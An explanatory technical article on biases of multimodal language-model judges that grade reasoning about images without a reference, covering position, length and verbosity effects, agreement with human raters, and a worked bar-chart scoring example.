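# Biases of multimodal language models that grade written reasoning without a reference

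## How a multimodal model grades a written rationale

A multimodal language model takes images and text as input and replies in text. Given a question about a chart or photograph, most current models write out some steps before they answer, such as what the image shows, which rule applies, and what follows. These steps are the model's rationale. A benchmark or training run can produce far more rationales than people have time to read, so researchers use another model to grade them. This model, called a judge, has been prompted or trained to score or compare other models' outputs. A multimodal judge receives the image along with the text, and often works from a rubric, a list of criteria that it scores separately.

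Sometimes the judge also receives a correct answer or a model solution. Often none is available, and the judge scores from only the question, the image and the rationale, which is called reference-free scoring. Its judgment can then be influenced by factors unrelated to whether the reasoning is right, such as the order of two answers, their length, or which model wrote them. Supplying a correct solution is the obvious remedy, but it can introduce other distortions. Much of the evidence for these effects comes from captions, short answers or text-only tasks, and less comes from rationales about images.

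### Why anyone scores the steps

Checking only the final answer is easy and is enough for many purposes, but a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. A benchmark that counts only answers then overestimates what the model can do, as Ai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) warned in *ProJudge*. This seems to be common with images. In *MM-THEBench*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,340 questions about images and videos with the steps needed to solve them, and ran 14 reasoning models on the questions. About half of the steps involve perception. The most frequent errors in the rationales were false statements about what the image or video showed, and these rarely led to a wrong answer. GPT-5, a model from 2025, answered 68% of the image questions correctly, while its rationales covered 59% of the annotated steps.

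The other use is in training. In reinforcement learning a model writes several attempts at a question, each attempt earns a number called a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. A reward that depends only on the final answer treats sound and unsound rationales alike. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRubric*, give a geometry problem whose answer is 20. One rationale derives 20 step by step. Another starts from 20, halves it to 10, adds 1 to get 11, and then announces that the answer should be 20 after all. Both would earn full reward. Jia and colleagues therefore mix two terms:

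reward = λ × (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) + (1 − λ) × (share of rubric checkpoints met)

Here λ is a weight between 0 and 1. They went through a training set of 38,870 questions four times, with eight attempts at each question every time. This produced over a million rationales, too many for people to mark. *Genesis* (2026) uses a similar reward, which adds up weighted scores from the judge model Qwen3-32B on separate criteria, such as whether neighbouring steps contradict each other.

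### One chart, four rationales

In a hypothetical example, a bar chart shows 40 for one year and 50 for the next, and the question is by what percentage the figure rose. The correct answer is 25%. The five-point rubric gives 2 points for reading both values correctly and 1 each for the method, the arithmetic and the final answer. As in many school exams, a misreading loses the points for reading but not the points for sound work afterwards with the wrong number.

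- Rationale A is short. The bars show 40 and 50, the rise is 10, and 10 ÷ 40 is 25%. It earns 5.
- Rationale B runs to several confident paragraphs. It describes the axes and the gridlines, states that the second bar clearly reaches 60, explains the formula for percentage change, and works out (60 − 40) ÷ 40 = 50%. It earns 2, for method and arithmetic.
- Rationale C reads the bars as 20 and 25, divides 5 by 20, and gets 25%. It earns 3.
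- Rationale D reads 40 and 50 correctly and then takes a shortcut: "10 is a quarter of 40", so the rise is 25%. It earns 5.

C is right by an ordinary kind of luck. A percentage rise depends only on the ratio of the two values, so a rise from 20 to 25 is the same percentage as a rise from 40 to 50. Anyone who misreads the scale of an axis by a constant factor will still get the correct percentage.

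A reward for the answer alone gives A, C and D 1 each and B 0. Under the mixed reward, with λ set at 0.5 and the five points used in place of the checkpoints, A and D still get 1, C drops to 0.8 and B gets 0.2. The rubric is meant to produce this improvement, which depends entirely on the judge noticing that C misread the chart. If the judge misses the error, C gets 1, the same as under the answer-only reward.

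### Scoring one, comparing two, ranking many

In pointwise judging, the judge scores one output on a scale. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) expresses this as a function, f(Q, I, R) = y, where Q is the question, I the image, R the response and y a whole number from 1 to 10. In pairwise judging, the judge picks the better of two outputs. In ranking, it puts a whole batch of outputs in order. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the first benchmark for multimodal judges, used all three methods. Its judges scored outputs from 1 to 5 and could declare ties in pairwise comparisons but not in rankings.

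Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, an early study of text-only judges, that the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of competitors. The four rationales above need four pointwise scores or six comparisons, while twenty would need 20 scores or 190 comparisons. But pointwise scores may miss small differences, and they are likely to shift when someone swaps the judge for a newer model. Pairwise verdicts also discard information, because "A beats B" is the same verdict whether B misread a bar or merely rounded badly.

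Studies combine rubric scores in different ways. Jia and colleagues take the share of checkpoints met. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) grade answers rather than rationales in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, a benchmark of intuitive judgements about images and videos. They have Claude Opus 5 mark each criterion as met or unmet, and an answer passes only if it meets every one. Under that rule, A and D pass, while B and C fail equally. Ai and colleagues have judges label each step of a rationale as correct or incorrect, assign each error to one of seven types, including errors in interpreting the image, and briefly explain its cause.

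### What the judge has to go on

A judge may grade with no reference, a reference answer, a reference chain, or a reference it generates itself. In any of these setups, it may or may not also receive the image. Several current systems do not provide the image, even though the questions are about images.

Without a reference, the judge can check a reading only against the image. If it ignores the image, B looks faultless, because its method and arithmetic are right and 50% does follow from 40 and 60. B then gets 5 out of 5, the same as A, and might well win a pairwise comparison because of its extra detail. This can happen when the judge doesn't receive the image, or when it receives the image but makes little use of it. Lee and colleagues replaced the image with a black rectangle and found that many judges' scores stayed high.

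Ai and colleagues give their judges a reference answer, which is the correct final answer without the steps. Even without the image, a judge told that the answer is 25% will take away B's point for the answer, leaving 4. A careful judge could also infer that if B's method and arithmetic are sound but its answer is wrong, a reading must be wrong, which brings B down to the correct score of 2. But C's method and arithmetic are sound and its answer matches the reference, which makes its false readings look confirmed. A judge with only the reference answer therefore gives C 5 instead of 3.

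A reference chain is a correct solution with its steps. For the chart, the steps might be to read 40 and 50, subtract to get 10, divide 10 by 40 and state 25%. This chain exposes C without the image, because it contains the true values. Huang and colleagues rely on this. Their judge, the text-only model Qwen3-32B from 2025, splits a rationale into steps, matches them to the annotated ones and then scores yes-or-no rubric items. Jia and colleagues also leave the image out, because their checkpoints describe what a good rationale should contain. A judge without the image can't apply a rubric item such as "Reads both values correctly". It can apply "States the values 40 and 50", but that item is part of a reference chain, so scoring with it is no longer reference-free.

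The reference chain causes trouble for D, which never divides 10 by 40. A judge that matches steps may withhold the point for method, and perhaps the one for arithmetic too. D then gets 4 or 3, and at 3 a correct rationale ties with C, which misread the chart. Researchers have tried to design around this problem. In *DRT*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) have their judge count the reference steps that a rationale reproduces, useful steps that divide up the work differently, and valid steps that go beyond the reference. The judge separately counts matches that rest on invented values. *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) describes a set of 283 graduate-level science problems, some of which have several reference solutions, and a rationale keeps its best score across them. Only 72 of the problems have a second solution, so for the other 211, a valid but unlisted route is compared with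 just one chain.

| Rationale | Deserved score | No reference | Reference answer | Reference chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, short and right | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B, long, reads 60 for 50 | 2 | 5 | 2 to 4 | 2 |
| C, reads 20 and 25 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| D, right by a shortcut | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 or 4 |

*Illustrative scores out of 5 from a judge that makes no use of the image. The last column assumes that the judge matches operations and not intermediate numbers.*

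Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the reference steps for Huang and colleagues, and human annotators then revised them. Of the 14 models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched those steps best on the image questions, although two others gave more correct answers. This may be because it explains itself well or because it lays out solutions the way the reference does. The published scores do not separate the two.

A self-generated reference is an answer or solution that the judge writes before it starts judging. Zheng and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 on ten text-only maths questions. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 gradings. When they told it to solve the problem first within the same prompt, the failures fell to 6, but it often repeated the mistake in the answer it was grading. When they had it solve the problem separately and then showed it its own solution, the failures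 fell to 3. Ai and colleagues similarly train multimodal judges to write a solution that should lead to the known answer before they mark the student's steps. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026), the judge corrects the two candidate answers against the image and compares each with the corrected version.

This assumes that the judge can read the image. A judge that also misread the second bar as 60 would write a reference ending in 50%. It would then give B 5 points and A 2, the reverse of the correct scores.

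### What counts as a bias

A bias is a change in score caused by a feature that does not affect quality, so not every grading mistake is a bias. Researchers test for a bias by comparing two equally good versions of a response that differ in that feature and checking whether the judge consistently scores one higher. Running this comparison with and without a reference shows whether the reference reduces the bias or shifts it. Lee and colleagues also require the score to fall when a change weakens the case for a response, such as replacing the right image with an unrelated one. Both tests are necessary because a judge that gave every rationale 7 out of 10 would show no bias but could not tell good rationales from bad ones.

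The biases that come up most often are these:

- Position bias: the verdict changes with the order in which the judge receives the material.
- Length bias: longer (or shorter) outputs score higher than their quality explains.
- Verbosity bias: a wordier version of an answer scores higher although the content is the same.
- Informativeness bias: the answer with more detail wins even when the detail contradicts the image.
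- Self-preference: a judge scores its own outputs higher than their quality warrants.

A perceptual error, such as B's 60, is by contrast a false statement in the rationale about what the image shows, which the judge is meant to catch.

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 as judges of text-only chat answers for three of these biases: position bias, verbosity bias and "self-enhancement bias", now more often called self-preference. They took the term "self-enhancement bias" from social cognition research, and position bias was already known from studies of human decisions. They had too little data to confirm self-enhancement bias. Position bias was strong in their judges, but Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found it negligible in five newer judges, also tested only on text.

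Many papers confuse length bias with verbosity bias. Length bias is a preference for longer answers when the answers differ in content, and a judge with this preference may be right, because some longer answers are more complete. Verbosity bias is a preference for the longer of two versions with the same content. Zheng and colleagues made such pairs by taking answers that contained a numbered list and putting a reworded copy of the list before the original, which added words but no information. Soumik tested both situations. In one set of pairs, the longer answer was a padded version nearly three times as long. In the other, the shorter answer had lost its ending. All five judges chose the complete answer over the truncated one at least 88% of the time, but only three of the five favoured padding. Telling a judge to ignore length would therefore be a poor remedy, because it would also make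 the judge less likely to reward completeness.

Detail complicates this further, because an answer can make more claims without using many more words. When Zou and colleagues equalised the lengths of answers about images, judges still leaned towards the more informative one. Rationale B is longer than A, wordier, more detailed and wrong. If a judge prefers B, that one choice doesn't show which of these features led to the preference.

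## How closely judges agree with human raters

Researchers can find out how often a judge is misled by answers like B by having people grade the same outputs and comparing the verdicts. The resulting agreement figure is hard to interpret because it depends on which outputs the researchers chose, how they put the question to the human raters, and how they handled undecided cases.

### The first multimodal comparison

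Chen and colleagues took 4,414 questions about images from 14 datasets. The tasks ranged from captioning photographs to reading charts and solving maths problems. Six models produced roughly 17,000 responses. The prompt asked for a detailed explanation, so the maths and chart responses are close to rationales, but the judges graded each response as a whole. Six of the paper's authors supplied the human labels. The strongest of the eleven judges was GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 version of GPT-4 with image input.

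GPT-4V agreed with the human raters in 77% of pairwise comparisons when ties were excluded and 64% when they were included. With ties excluded, agreement was 85% for charts and 80% for maths, but only 65% for a set of school science questions. Its pointwise scores matched the human scores less well, with a correlation of 0.49. Gemini Pro Vision, Google's model from the same period, reached 0.30.

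Gemini's correlation was low partly because it gave nearly everything about 4 out of 5. Its scores did far better when Chen and colleagues showed people a judge's finished verdict and asked whether they agreed. People accepted 68% of Gemini's scores and 70% of GPT-4V's. Someone who would have given a 3 can easily accept a 4 when shown it. Agreement rates from people who review a verdict are therefore not comparable with those from people who grade independently.

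The judges also gave inconsistent results when the same grading was repeated. Chen and colleagues ran each grading six times and counted how often more than half of the results were identical. This happened in 68% of GPT-4V's pairwise comparisons and 61% of its pointwise scorings. It happened in only 5% of Gemini's pointwise scorings, which makes its scores too unstable to agree closely with any rater's.

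Making the judges reason for longer did not improve their agreement with people. Chen and colleagues had them work through the question and the image in three extra steps before grading. The judges then made fewer false statements in their analyses, but on a subset of the data GPT-4V's no-tie agreement with people fell from 81% to 73%. Chen and colleagues say the likely reason is that mistakes in the extra steps carried over into the verdict.

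### Two findings on order and length

Chen and colleagues looked for three biases, including self-preference, which they call egocentric bias. GPT-4V scored its own responses slightly higher than others', while Gemini scored all sources about equally. GPT-4V's responses may have been better, so the higher scores are weak evidence of bias.

LLaVA and CogVLM, two open models from 2023, showed clear position bias, repeatedly choosing the answer in the same position. When LLaVA ranked a batch of responses and the prompt contained a sample ranking such as ABCD, it returned that sequence 88% of the time. It seems to have been copying the sample rather than favouring whichever response came first. Adding more examples to the prompt reduced the problem.

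In an experiment on length, GPT-4 was asked to lengthen the responses without seeing the images, while keeping the original meaning. The judges then scored the longer versions. Scores rose by an average of 0.6 points with GPT-4V and 0.75 with Gemini, which is a lot on a scale from 1 to 5. But the experiment doesn't cleanly isolate verbosity bias, because GPT-4 may have improved the wording or added explanation, and the scoring prompt asked the judges to reward comprehensiveness and fine detail, though it also told them not to let length influence the score.

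Ge, Chen and colleagues (2023) reported more reassuring results for GPT-4V as a judge in *MLLM-Bench*, a benchmark of 420 questions about images. GPT-4V compares each model's answer with one from a fixed opponent, LLaVA-v1.5-13B. When the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, 80.3% of the verdicts stayed the same, and the rest slightly favoured the second answer. They also plotted GPT-4V's preference against the difference in length between the answers and found a negligible effect.

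The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Chen and colleagues' clearest cases of position bias were LLaVA and CogVLM, not GPT-4V, and a swap test that leaves 80% of verdicts unchanged still changes one in five. Some of those changes may not be due to order, because GPT-4V often changed its verdict when Chen and colleagues asked again. Separating this inconsistency from position bias would require repeating each comparison in the original order as well as in the swapped one. Ge and colleagues randomised the order of answers in their main evaluation, which stops either side from benefiting on average, but any single verdict may still depend on the order.

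The length tests measured different things. Chen and colleagues' test comes close to measuring verbosity bias, while Ge and colleagues compared answers by different models and so measured length bias. If the longer answers in Ge and colleagues' data also contained more mistakes, the judge's preference for length and its penalty for mistakes could cancel out, and length would appear to have no effect. Their judge also received one to three criteria for each question, written by volunteers, and some criteria contain the answer, such as a percentage increase of 12.78% or a height between 165 and 175 cm. A judge that can check an answer against a number may be less influenced by length, but it is no longer scoring without a reference.

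### What an agreement of 88% can mean

Ge and colleagues also compared GPT-4V with four undergraduates on 252 pairs of answers. GPT-4V agreed with the students' majority vote on 147 of 167 pairs (88%) when it had the criteria and on 154 of 186 (83%) when it did not. The remaining pairs did not count as valid evaluations. The higher percentage is weak evidence for written criteria, because GPT-4V matched the majority on fewer pairs with them and had fewer valid evaluations. The paper's figures for agreement with individual students contradict each other. Agreement rises with the criteria for all four students in the main results but falls for all four in the appendix, which gives the counts.

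The choice of opponents also affects the agreement rate. The 252 pairs compare LLaVA-v1.5-13B with three models, two of them much weaker. In the full benchmark, GPT-4V picked a winner in 956 comparisons between LLaVA and these three models, and chose LLaVA in 727 (76%). If the students favored LLaVA as often, a judge that always chose LLaVA would agree with them about three-quarters of the time.

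Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of cheap agreement. It measures how far two graders agree beyond what chance would produce, given how often each of them uses each verdict:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose a person marks 80 of 100 steps correct and 20 wrong. A judge that marks all 100 correct agrees with the person on 80 steps, but chance agreement is also 80%, so its kappa is 0.

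A second judge marks 20 steps wrong, and 12 of these are among the 20 the person marked wrong. It misses 8 faulty steps and marks 8 sound ones wrong, so it agrees with the person on 84 of the 100 steps. By chance, both graders would say "correct" 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and "wrong" 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, for a total chance agreement of 68%. Kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. The second judge is clearly more useful than the first, though its raw agreement is only four points higher. The 84% figure also doesn't show that the judge misses 8 of the 20 faulty steps.

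For Ge and colleagues' 88% agreement, with votes split 76 to 24 on both sides, the formula gives a kappa of about 0.67. That is respectable, given that the students agreed with one another on only 80% to 88% of pairs, but it is well short of the near-perfect match that 88% might suggest.

### Agreement on single steps

For rationales, agreement between judges and people on individual steps is more relevant. ProJudgeBench, the test set by Ai and colleagues, has 2,400 solutions to problems in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, some of which include images. Human experts marked more than 50,000 steps as correct or wrong and gave each wrong step an error type. About 22% of the steps are wrong, so a judge that marked every step as correct would be right about 78% of the time.

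| Judge | Right about whether a step is correct | Right about the error type, all errors | Right about the error type, visual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 44.9% | 9.6% |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 78.9% | 17.1% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 72.6% | 35.3% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72.5% | 35.5% | 26.6% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 25.6% | 6.8% | 0% |
| InternVL2.5-8B after training | 84.5% | 45.4% | 31.0% |
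| *Marks every step correct* | *about 78%* | *0%* | *0%* |

*Selected results from Ai and colleagues; the last row is a calculation from the share of wrong steps. The judges date from 2024 and early 2025.*

These results are poor compared with the last row. InternVL2.5-38B barely beats a judge that approves everything, and both Gemini models fall below it. GPT-4o is about seven points ahead of that judge. If GPT-4o flagged as many steps as wrong as the experts did, its kappa would be about 0.56 and it would be missing roughly a third of the faulty steps. The smallest model tested, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, scored 11%. Marking every step as wrong would score about 22%, so much of the model's output was probably unusable.

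The last column matters most for rationales about images. GPT-4o was the best untrained judge overall, but it correctly labelled fewer than one in ten of the visual errors. Both Gemini models correctly labelled nearly three times as many, despite their lower overall accuracy, so choosing an untrained judge by its overall agreement with people would mean passing over the two that were best at labelling these errors. GPT-4o may have noticed some of the errors but labelled them as something else, such as faulty reasoning. The published accuracies don't separate mislabelled errors from missed ones, though only the missed ones would do harm under a rubric that only covers whether a step is correct.

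Accuracy also depended on difficulty. Ai and colleagues report that Gemini 2.0 correctly judged 80% of the steps in high-school problems but only 56% in one set of olympiad problems, where few people could check its judgments.

Training on 173,000 marked solutions raised the small InternVL model's score from 26% to 84.5%, and the model overtook GPT-4o on visual errors. Its size therefore did not make its earlier failure unavoidable. Part of the gain may have come from learning the required answer format.

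### Agreement on single criteria

A judge can also agree with people on one criterion and not on another. Huang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *MM-OPERA*, tested this on a task that asks models to explain what connects two pictures, such as an armadillo and a piece of Kevlar fabric (both protect what is underneath). The judge works from text and has a reference answer, so this is not reference-free scoring. It rewrites each explanation as a chain of steps and scores every step on three criteria:

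- Reasonableness, from 0 to 1: whether the step follows plausibly.
- Distinctiveness, from 0 to 1: whether the link is specific and not vague.
- Knowledgeability, 0 or 1: whether the step brings in relevant knowledge.

The score for a step is 0.9 × reasonableness × distinctiveness + 0.1 × knowledgeability. A step rated 0.8 for reasonableness, 0.5 for distinctiveness and 1 for knowledgeability scores 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46. The judge then adds up the step scores, giving later steps less weight.

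Eight people with relevant expertise scored 200 of these chains. On knowledgeability, GPT-4o matched their majority vote 83.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.65. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 53%, so the verdicts were fairly evenly split and class imbalance did little to raise the 83.5%. Although lower, 83.5% is a better result here than GPT-4o's 85% on Ai and colleagues' steps.

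Knowledgeability can add at most 0.1 to a step's score, and the other two criteria supply the remaining 0.9. On those two, the judge's scores had correlations of 0.72 and 0.68 with the human averages. These correlations are good, but they would be the same if the judge scored everything 0.2 too high, so Huang, Ke and colleagues also compared the total scores. The average gap between judge and human totals was 0.20, on totals that mostly averaged between 1.1 and 1.6 for this task.

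They also checked the same judge for bias. When they shuffled the order of the reference answer and the model's answer in the prompt, scores on a simpler 0-to-4 scale moved by less than 0.1 on average. The correlation between length and score was 0.38 on that scale and 0.29 for the step-by-step scores, after they removed the 1-point responses, which tend to be short and vague. They consider this correlation acceptable because good explanations often need more words. That is plausible, but it could be tested by checking whether human scores for the same responses rise as much with length. If the judge's scores rise faster, the difference is a sign of bias.

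### People have biases too

Even that comparison depends on the human scores being sound. Chen and colleagues told their human raters to ignore a response's length, its position and the model's name. They gave the model judges much the same instructions, but the judges still gave longer responses higher scores. The instructions may not have fully worked on people either.

Biases that a judge shares with human raters are a particular problem because they raise agreement. Suppose a judge and human raters compare 100 pairs of answers. In 80 pairs one answer is clearly better, and the judge and the raters all choose it. In the other 20 the answers are equally good but one is longer, and the judge always chooses the longer one. If the raters choose at random in those 20, they will match the judge in about 10, and overall agreement will be about 90%. If they also always choose the longer answer,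 agreement will be 100%, even though the judge's choices are the same.

Human labels can also be biased by the material that researchers give the raters. Ai and colleagues gave their experts a full reference solution for each problem, to make the marking easier and more accurate, but gave the judges only the final answer. An expert who has just read one solution may mark a valid shortcut more harshly, like the one in rationale D. If the expert marks the shortcut wrong and the judge correctly accepts it, the judge's measured accuracy falls. Ai and colleagues had some solutions marked twice and reviewed the disagreements, which catches careless marking but not a bias that all the experts picked up from the same reference.

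### Where averages hide the errors

Disagreements between judges and people may also occur mostly in one kind of case. *MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025), for example, had human raters and three model judges compare spoken replies, without images, from ten speech models and from real people. It found that the model judges agreed with the human raters when the gap in quality was clear or the criteria were explicit, but that they showed position and length biases.

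Human raters placed the replies from real people fifth out of eleven, while GPT-4o Realtime placed them tenth, Gemini 2.5 Pro ninth, and Qwen-Omni-Turbo last. The ratings were close together, so exact places mean little, but all three judges ranked these replies lower than the human raters did. Averaging the three judges' ratings would not have corrected this error, and it would barely lower a figure for overall agreement because it affected only one of the eleven competitors.

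Agreement with human raters doesn't show that a judge used the image. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4V compare responses without the images on a sample of about a tenth of their data. It picked the same winner as the human raters in 87% of the pairs without ties, compared with 77% with images on the full data. The samples differ, so this doesn't mean that images made it worse. But most pairs in the sample must have been decidable from the text alone, perhaps because one response was vague, off the point or badly argued.

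A judge can't tell from the text alone that a fluent rationale misreads the image. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 rationales are like B, with sound arithmetic based on a misreading, and a judge approves all 50 but grades the other 950 exactly as people do. Its agreement with people would be 95%, higher than any judge in these studies achieved, even though it missed every misreading.

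## Changing the order, length or detail of an answer

Changing one feature of an answer at a time can show what led a judge to its verdict, which agreement figures can't. Order is the easiest feature to isolate, because swapping two answers leaves their wording intact. Length is harder because extra words often add content, and adding detail always changes what an answer claims. Few of these experiments use full rationales.

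### Swapping two answers

In a swap test, the judge compares answers A and B twice, once with A first and once with B first. A judge that responds only to content picks the same answer both times. If it instead picks whichever answer came first both times, or whichever came second, its verdict has changed, either because of the order or by chance. A judge that chose at random would change its verdict half the time, and those changes would split evenly between favoring the first position and favoring the second, so an uneven split indicates position bias.

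In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of 80 text-only questions twice to produce pairs of very similar answers, then asked three models to judge each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of the pairs. It favoured the answer shown first in 30% and the one shown second in 5%, a gap far too large to be noise. Claude-v1 was consistent in only 24% of pairs and favoured the first answer in 75%. This was partly a preference for the name "Assistant A", since Claude-v1's consistency rose to 56% when the researchers renamed the assistants in the prompt.

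Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2025) ran a swap test on charts in a paper with the same main title as Soumik's, *Judging the Judges*. They tested 13 small open models, all released by early 2025, as judges of open-ended answers and captions written by Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku. These texts explain what a chart shows but are not step-by-step solutions. The researchers treated the verdicts of GPT-4o and LLaVA-Critic-70B as correct. As a check, two of the researchers rated 100 responses, and their scores differed from the two models' by an average of 0.93 and 0.81 points on a five-point scale.

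| Judge | Agreement with the two reference judges | Verdicts changed by the swap | Length-bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 78.6% | 39.6% | 76.4% |
| InternLM-XComposer2.5-7B | 70.7% | 35.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 64.8% | 35.8% | 21.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 56.6% | 59.6% | 69.8% |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 51.5% | 45.5% | 37.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 28.1% | 71.9% | 55.1% |

*Selected results from Laskar and colleagues. Agreement is the mean over their three sets of chart tasks. The judges date from 2024.*

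Even the most consistent judges changed more than a third of their verdicts. LLaVA-Critic-7B, a model trained specifically for judging, agreed most often with the reference judges but had the highest length-bias rate.

Two judges that are not in the table show that testing in only one order can overstate a judge's agreement with the reference. XGen-MM agreed with the reference judges on about 73% of pairs, but the swap changed 79% of its verdicts. When a verdict changes, at most one of the two versions can match the reference. If both figures cover the same pairs, XGen-MM's agreement averaged over the two orders can't exceed 100 − 79 ÷ 2, or about 60%, so 73% in one order means less than 50% in the other. LLaVA-Next-v1.6 has the same problem, with 75% agreement and 77% of verdicts changed. Perhaps the better answer was usually in the position that these judges favour, or perhaps the reference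 judges favoured the same position.

Tests on more varied images also found position bias. Lee and colleagues ran a swap test on five multimodal judges, using 200 questions from their benchmark that each had two good responses. The judges differed widely in how often they kept the same preference after the swap.

In *FLEX-Judge*, Ko, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained two 7-billion-parameter judges on about 1,000 written judgments of text and tested them on Chen and colleagues' image questions. Both judges, especially FLEX-Omni-7B, chose the first response more often than human raters did, although the researchers' standard prompt includes an instruction to avoid order bias. Both also declared fewer ties. These results may be connected, because a judge that avoids ties may use order to choose between equal answers. But the comparison uses overall totals and doesn't swap the responses in each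 pair, so it can't show which verdicts depended on order.

### Order when there is only one rationale

When a judge scores a single rationale against a rubric, there is no second answer to swap it with, but other parts of the prompt can still be reordered, including the possible scores, the criteria and the steps of the rationale. The available tests of these orders use only text.

In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) treat choosing a score from a list as a multiple-choice question. They tested six open-weight judges from the GPT-OSS, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3 families, released in 2025 and 2026, on chat answers, stories and news summaries. For a five-point scale, they listed the scores in ten orders, five rotations of 1-2-3-4-5 and five of 5-4-3-2-1, so that each score appears twice in each position. If a summary deserves a 4, a judge that reads the score descriptions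 should choose the 4 wherever it appears. Over the ten orders, it would then choose each position 20% of the time.

On the news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first more often (27.8%) than the last (16.8%), while the larger GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the judge, so no fixed order works for all of them. The bias also appeared on scales with two, three and nine options. For five of the six judges, it was weakest on the three- or five-point scale. Two-point scales matter most for rationales, because many rubrics mark each item as met or unmet.

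Reordering the rubric shifted scores enough to change the top-scoring response for 15% to 41% of prompts that several models had answered. A training method that keeps the highest-scoring attempt would then sometimes keep a different one only because the rubric's order changed.

Xu and colleagues also found that scores shifted when they reordered the criteria in prompts that requested several scores at once, four for summaries and six for stories. The chart rubric from earlier covers the readings, the method, the arithmetic and the answer. If the answer came first, a judge that had just marked 25% as correct might be more lenient about rationale C's false readings. An experiment on rationales about images could test this by listing the same criteria in different orders.

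The effect of an error's position in the chain of steps is harder to study. *ToolComp* (2025) comes closest. In its text-only benchmark, a model solves problems by calling a series of tools, such as a search engine or a calculator, and judges choose the better of two possible next steps at various points. Most of the judges struggled with steps between 60% and 80% of the way through. *ToolComp* suggests that these steps are harder because they often combine the results of earlier tool calls. The analysis also shows where the failures occurred but not what share of the steps at each point the judges got wrong, so a stretch with more decisions will tend to contain more failures.

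A cleaner test would place the same error early in one rationale and late in another. This is difficult with images because a model usually reads the values first and every later step depends on them. If rationale B misread the bar only in its last step, the argument would change as well as the order. One workable version would keep the steps unchanged and add an incidental false statement, such as the wrong colour for a bar, at the beginning or the end.

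### Longer answers and wordier ones

Lee and colleagues tested verbosity bias on the same 200 questions. They wrote a longer version of each response by hand, adding filler and redundant sentences without changing the meaning. Each judge compared the original with the longer version in both orders. A judge's score is the share of comparisons in which it preferred the original. Using both orders averages out the effect of position, so a judge that always chooses the first answer scores 50% on this test, although it would score 0 on the swap test.

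The judges did worse on the verbosity test than on the swap test, and some strongly favoured the padded version. Judges that did poorly on one test also tended to do poorly on the other. The two scores are not quite comparable, because the swap test measures whether a judge is consistent, whatever it prefers, while the verbosity test measures whether it prefers the shorter text. A judge that doesn't penalise filler and chooses at random will score about 50% on the verbosity test, so only scores well below that show a preference for padding.

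In Zheng and colleagues' 2023 test with repeated lists, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version for 21 of 23 text-only answers. GPT-4 did so for only two, which shows that a strong judge could already resist at least this crude form of padding. Three of Soumik's five newer text-only judges still favoured padding, so newer models don't reliably avoid the problem.

The chart results are about length bias, not verbosity bias. Laskar and colleagues checked whether a judge's wrong choices were related to length, and their rates seem to give the share of wrong verdicts that favored the longer answer. If so, LLaVA-Critic-7B's 76.4% applies only to the roughly 21% of comparisons it got wrong, which means it wrongly chose the longer answer in about 16% of all comparisons. Phi-3.5-Vision has a lower rate, 69.8%, but makes twice as many mistakes, so it wrongly chose the longer answer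 in about 30% of comparisons. LLaVA-Critic-7B would then be the most biased judge by rate, but its preference for length would not lead to the most errors.

A judge with a low rate on this measure can still have a length bias. If only 21.5% of Qwen2-VL-7B's mistakes favoured the longer answer, the rest were ties, unusable outputs or choices of the shorter answer, and a judge that often wrongly chooses the shorter answer is also biased by length. The reference judges may have a length preference too. If LLaVA-Critic-7B has the same preference, the mistakes it shares with them count as correct verdicts and are left out of the rate.

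In a second test in the same study, Laskar and colleagues wrote detailed instructions on format, length and structure for 400 charts. For each chart, they prepared one response that followed the instructions and another with similar content that ignored them. LLaVA-Critic-7B identified the compliant response only 45.5% of the time, compared with 93.5% for mPLUG-Owl3-7B. The researchers suggest that LLaVA-Critic's training data may have lacked such cases. A preference for length could also have contributed to its errors wherever the response that ignored the instructions was longer.

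Ko and colleagues compared their judges' preferences with human preferences for answers of different lengths. This separates bias from deserved credit for length better than a simple correlation does. Both judges followed the human pattern closely and did not consistently choose long answers, which is reassuring unless the human raters also had a length bias.

### When the more detailed answer is wrong

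Rationale B would be a problem even if it were as short as A, because it describes gridlines and axes and gives its false value confidently. Zou and colleagues studied how such detail affects judges of answers about images. In one of their examples, a judge compared two answers to a question about the name of a park, one correctly noting that the image doesn't show it and the other giving an invented name, supposedly inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the invented name, although when the researchers asked the same model the question directly, it correctly replied that the name was not visible.

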